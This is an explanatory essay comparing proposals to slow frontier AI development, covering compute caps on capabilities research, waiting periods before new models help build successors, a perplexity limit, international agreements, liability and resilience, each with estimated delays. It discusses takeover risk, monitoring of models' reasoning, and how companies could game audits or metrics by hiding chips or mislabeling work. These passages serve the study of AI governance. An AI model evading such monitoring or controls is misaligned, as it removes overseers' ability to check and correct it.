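|---|---|---|
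| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' use that the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other use by customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers and only 7 to safety and other research. The plan therefore works mainly by slowing capabilities research, though the share for other research almost triples.

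A company could get around the verification by not reporting some of its compute or by labeling capabilities research as something else. Larsen and Dean think this could happen without anyone deciding to lie, since employees would have good reason to classify doubtful cases in the company's favor. They consider their basic auditing method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than it reported.

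They also want false reports to have legal consequences. Companies could first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial statements.

### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to set up something more lasting.

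The AI Futures Project estimates such delays with a computer model of AI progress. A much simpler formula shows why a year is a plausible answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software depends on both the people (or AI systems) doing research and the chips that run their experiments:

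**speed of progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 15% of compute leaves it with 4.4 times less. If labor stays the same, progress slows by a factor of 4.4^0.45, or about 1.9. But automated researchers also run on the capped chips. If they did all the research and their number fell in proportion to compute, progress would slow by the full factor of 4.4.

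ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, gives the AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything as July 2027, about six months after the cap would start. Six months of progress would take between 12 and 26 months under the cap, so the delay would be between 6 and 20 months. Growth in companies' total compute would shorten the longer delays. If it grew 2.8-fold a year, as the forecast assumes, 15% of the total would equal the original 66% after about 17 months.

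The forecast is much less certain than this arithmetic. ronbodkin changed one main assumption, so that AI improves more slowly at judging which results will be valuable outside the laboratory. This moved the forecast from June 2027 to February 2029, a larger change than the cap is supposed to produce.

Some researchers doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who expects AI to keep improving but sees no reason to expect a singularity, a point after which everything changes. If they are right, a cap on compute would still slow AI and have similar drawbacks, but it would prevent a smaller danger.

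Tadepalli offers some evidence that compute matters. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. But Anthropic's research compute also grew, and a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they have more ideas to test. Once Tadepalli counts that growth, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half, and a limit on research compute looks more effective.

A regulator may be able to give safety research more compute without slowing capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which the extra compute can come from customers. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, giving safety research more of the customers' compute early on reduces it to 51%. If the chance is 25% at full speed, it falls to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance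 by at most one more percentage point.

This is almost the reverse of Larsen and Dean's example, in which customers gain most of the compute. Whether Gan's approach is better than a slowdown depends on how much extra compute helps safety researchers, and nobody has measured that well. Gan's approach looks better if they mainly lack chips, while a slowdown looks better if they mainly need time to think and to study each generation of models.

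### Waiting before new models help build the next

Amodei prefers other ways of slowing down. His November 2026 essay rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five principles for a US law:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
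4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. The law paces frontier development more generally.

For the fourth, he suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. For the fifth, he favors blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

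Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, after dozens had moved earlier.

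Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what such waits would achieve. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) covers when AI could fully automate AI research and when it could do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers when *superintelligence* (ASI) could arrive. The table also includes the estimate for the cap, for comparison.

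| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
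| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

A wait can delay later milestones by more than its own length because it applies to each new AI model in turn. But it does not add years, because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The six-week delay has the smallest effect because the company's research continues during it. Lifland thinks the model used for these estimates slightly underestimates that effect.

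These figures agree partly because they come from the same model, so they are better for comparing measures than for predicting dates. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as roughly equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and favors combining the two. A cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a waiting period last longer.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

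OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity would apply to the model itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Log-perplexity* is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better models have lower scores. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.69 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%.

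Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI better, for example by finding a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each score is an average per token, and models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's values of −log(*p*) add up to 690. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.69, while one that divides it into 1,300 scores 0.53 and appears to have crossed the limit. Companies could solve this by dividing the total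 by the number of characters and using the same test passages.

A bigger problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of that progress.

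Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game the measure. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur. An auditor would easily notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. They still support the proposal because a shared standard would give companies something to improve on.

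Each of these measures also creates an *overhang*, a stock of unused potential that could produce a sudden jump if the limit ended. Under a perplexity limit, companies would develop better methods without using them in a large training run. Under a waiting period, they would have finished models ready for use. A company that abandoned a 15% cap could return to 66% within days, giving it 4.4 times as much research compute. Larsen and colleagues think the time gained is usually worth this risk, especially if governments lift the limits gradually.

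### Do the alternatives need an account of compute?

Lifland argues that nearly all pacing plans need a verified account of compute, except the extreme option of switching off the chips. A company could use unmonitored chips to break almost any rule. To enforce a waiting period, for example, an auditor would have to know that no internal job was using the new model and that no chips were missing from the records. The auditor would also have to check that the company was not getting research help from a public version of the model or from a competitor's model.

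This is a convincing argument for a complete list of chips and the models that run on them. It is a weaker argument for dividing all the work into capabilities and safety research, the hardest part of Larsen and Dean's plan. A ban on all internal use of a new model would not require that division. Amodei's waiting period would require some of it, because it forbids using the model to improve later ones but allows other uses.

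Rougher records might be enough to enforce a limit on pretraining. A very large run occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, so an auditor could find it without classifying thousands of small jobs. But Lifland also wants to slow the discovery of better methods, and much of that research consists of small experiments.

Embedded evaluators could replace part of the account because they are good at checking what work is for. They can read code, attend meetings and ask employees what they are working on, so they might discover a project that a company had hidden under a harmless label. They would be much less likely to discover chips rented in another company's name, so a chip inventory is better for checking that nothing is missing.

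Anthropic began its 14-day wait without any published account of its compute, which shows that a company can slow itself down without one. But without such an account, its competitors have no comparable way to check that it is keeping its promise, and they are less likely to slow down too if they have to take its word.

### International plans

Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Amodei puts much less weight on an agreement. Besides the domestic law, he supports three of the chip bills in Congress because he thinks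 holding China back lets American companies be more careful.

Lifland names two possible agreements between countries. In the first, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, countries would coordinate the pace of frontier AI development as part of a broader set of policies. The second would adapt measures the group suggested for the United States in August 2026, which it says are also promising between countries. These include reserving compute for customers and for published safety research, and limiting which models may help with AI research. Such measures would leave most chips running but change what they are used for.

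The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a stricter agreement, called Plan S. Like Barnett's scheme, it would ban very large training runs and require nearly all AI chips to be kept in monitored data centers. Chip owners would therefore lose much more control over their hardware than under a cap on research.

The stricter treatment of chips would make some of the inspectors' work easier. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to know how many operations a run used. A research cap also requires them to know what each job was for, which means studying the plans of a rival country's leading companies. Neither government is likely to allow that soon.

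Hidden chips would threaten both agreements, and the threat grows as the limit gets tighter. Under a 15% cap, a company with 2 million H100-equivalents could use 300,000 of them for capabilities research. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought more than 600,000 into China by the end of 2025. If a government hid half of those from an agreement and used that half entirely for capabilities research, it could run a secret project as large as the biggest legal one.

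### Clearer pacing, or something else

People who favor pacing often mean different things by it. Leicht complains that "no one knows what that means" and separates three versions. Input limits, such as a compute cap, reduce the resources available for AI development. Safety gates stop development until a model meets a standard. Speed limits restrict how much progress is allowed in a given time. Leicht thinks input limits are easy to agree on but fairly easy to game, and that lasting pacing would need all three in sequence.

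Safety gates have problems too. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their best guess at the ideal rule was a limit on risk itself, such as requiring companies to keep existential risk below 1% a month. That limit would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year, and it would require assessors to tell 1% from 2%, which nobody can reliably do. Lifland now prefers compute caps to gates, at least for the moment, because disputes over whether a model is safe enough seem unavoidable.

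Leicht expects politicians to slow AI down anyway once they are frightened enough. If nobody has prepared a workable method by then, they may shut down a company or ban new models. He therefore objects mainly to how little the supporters of pacing have worked out, rather than to pacing itself.

Others would rely on *liability*, which makes companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Liability doesn't require anyone to count chips, and it lets companies decide how to be careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a law should leave existing liability in place but that liability is not "enough alone to ensure safety," and agrees. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. For smaller harms, liability is probably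 the better tool, because it applies to any careless company, even one that uses little compute.

*Resilience* means preparing society to withstand dangerous AI, for instance by repairing software and stockpiling medical supplies. This work helps even if controls on compute fail, and it also protects against open-weight models and ordinary accidents. Leicht argues that pacing supports resilience by giving defenders more time, since they may still be dealing with one model when an open-weight equivalent comes out. Slower progress could also reduce the need for detailed safety rules, so he thinks people who generally oppose regulation might accept pacing.

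Jeremy Howard prefers regulating how AI is used to regulating its development. This approach suits problems like discrimination and fraud, but it does much less about an AI system that causes harm inside the company developing it, before anyone has put it to use.
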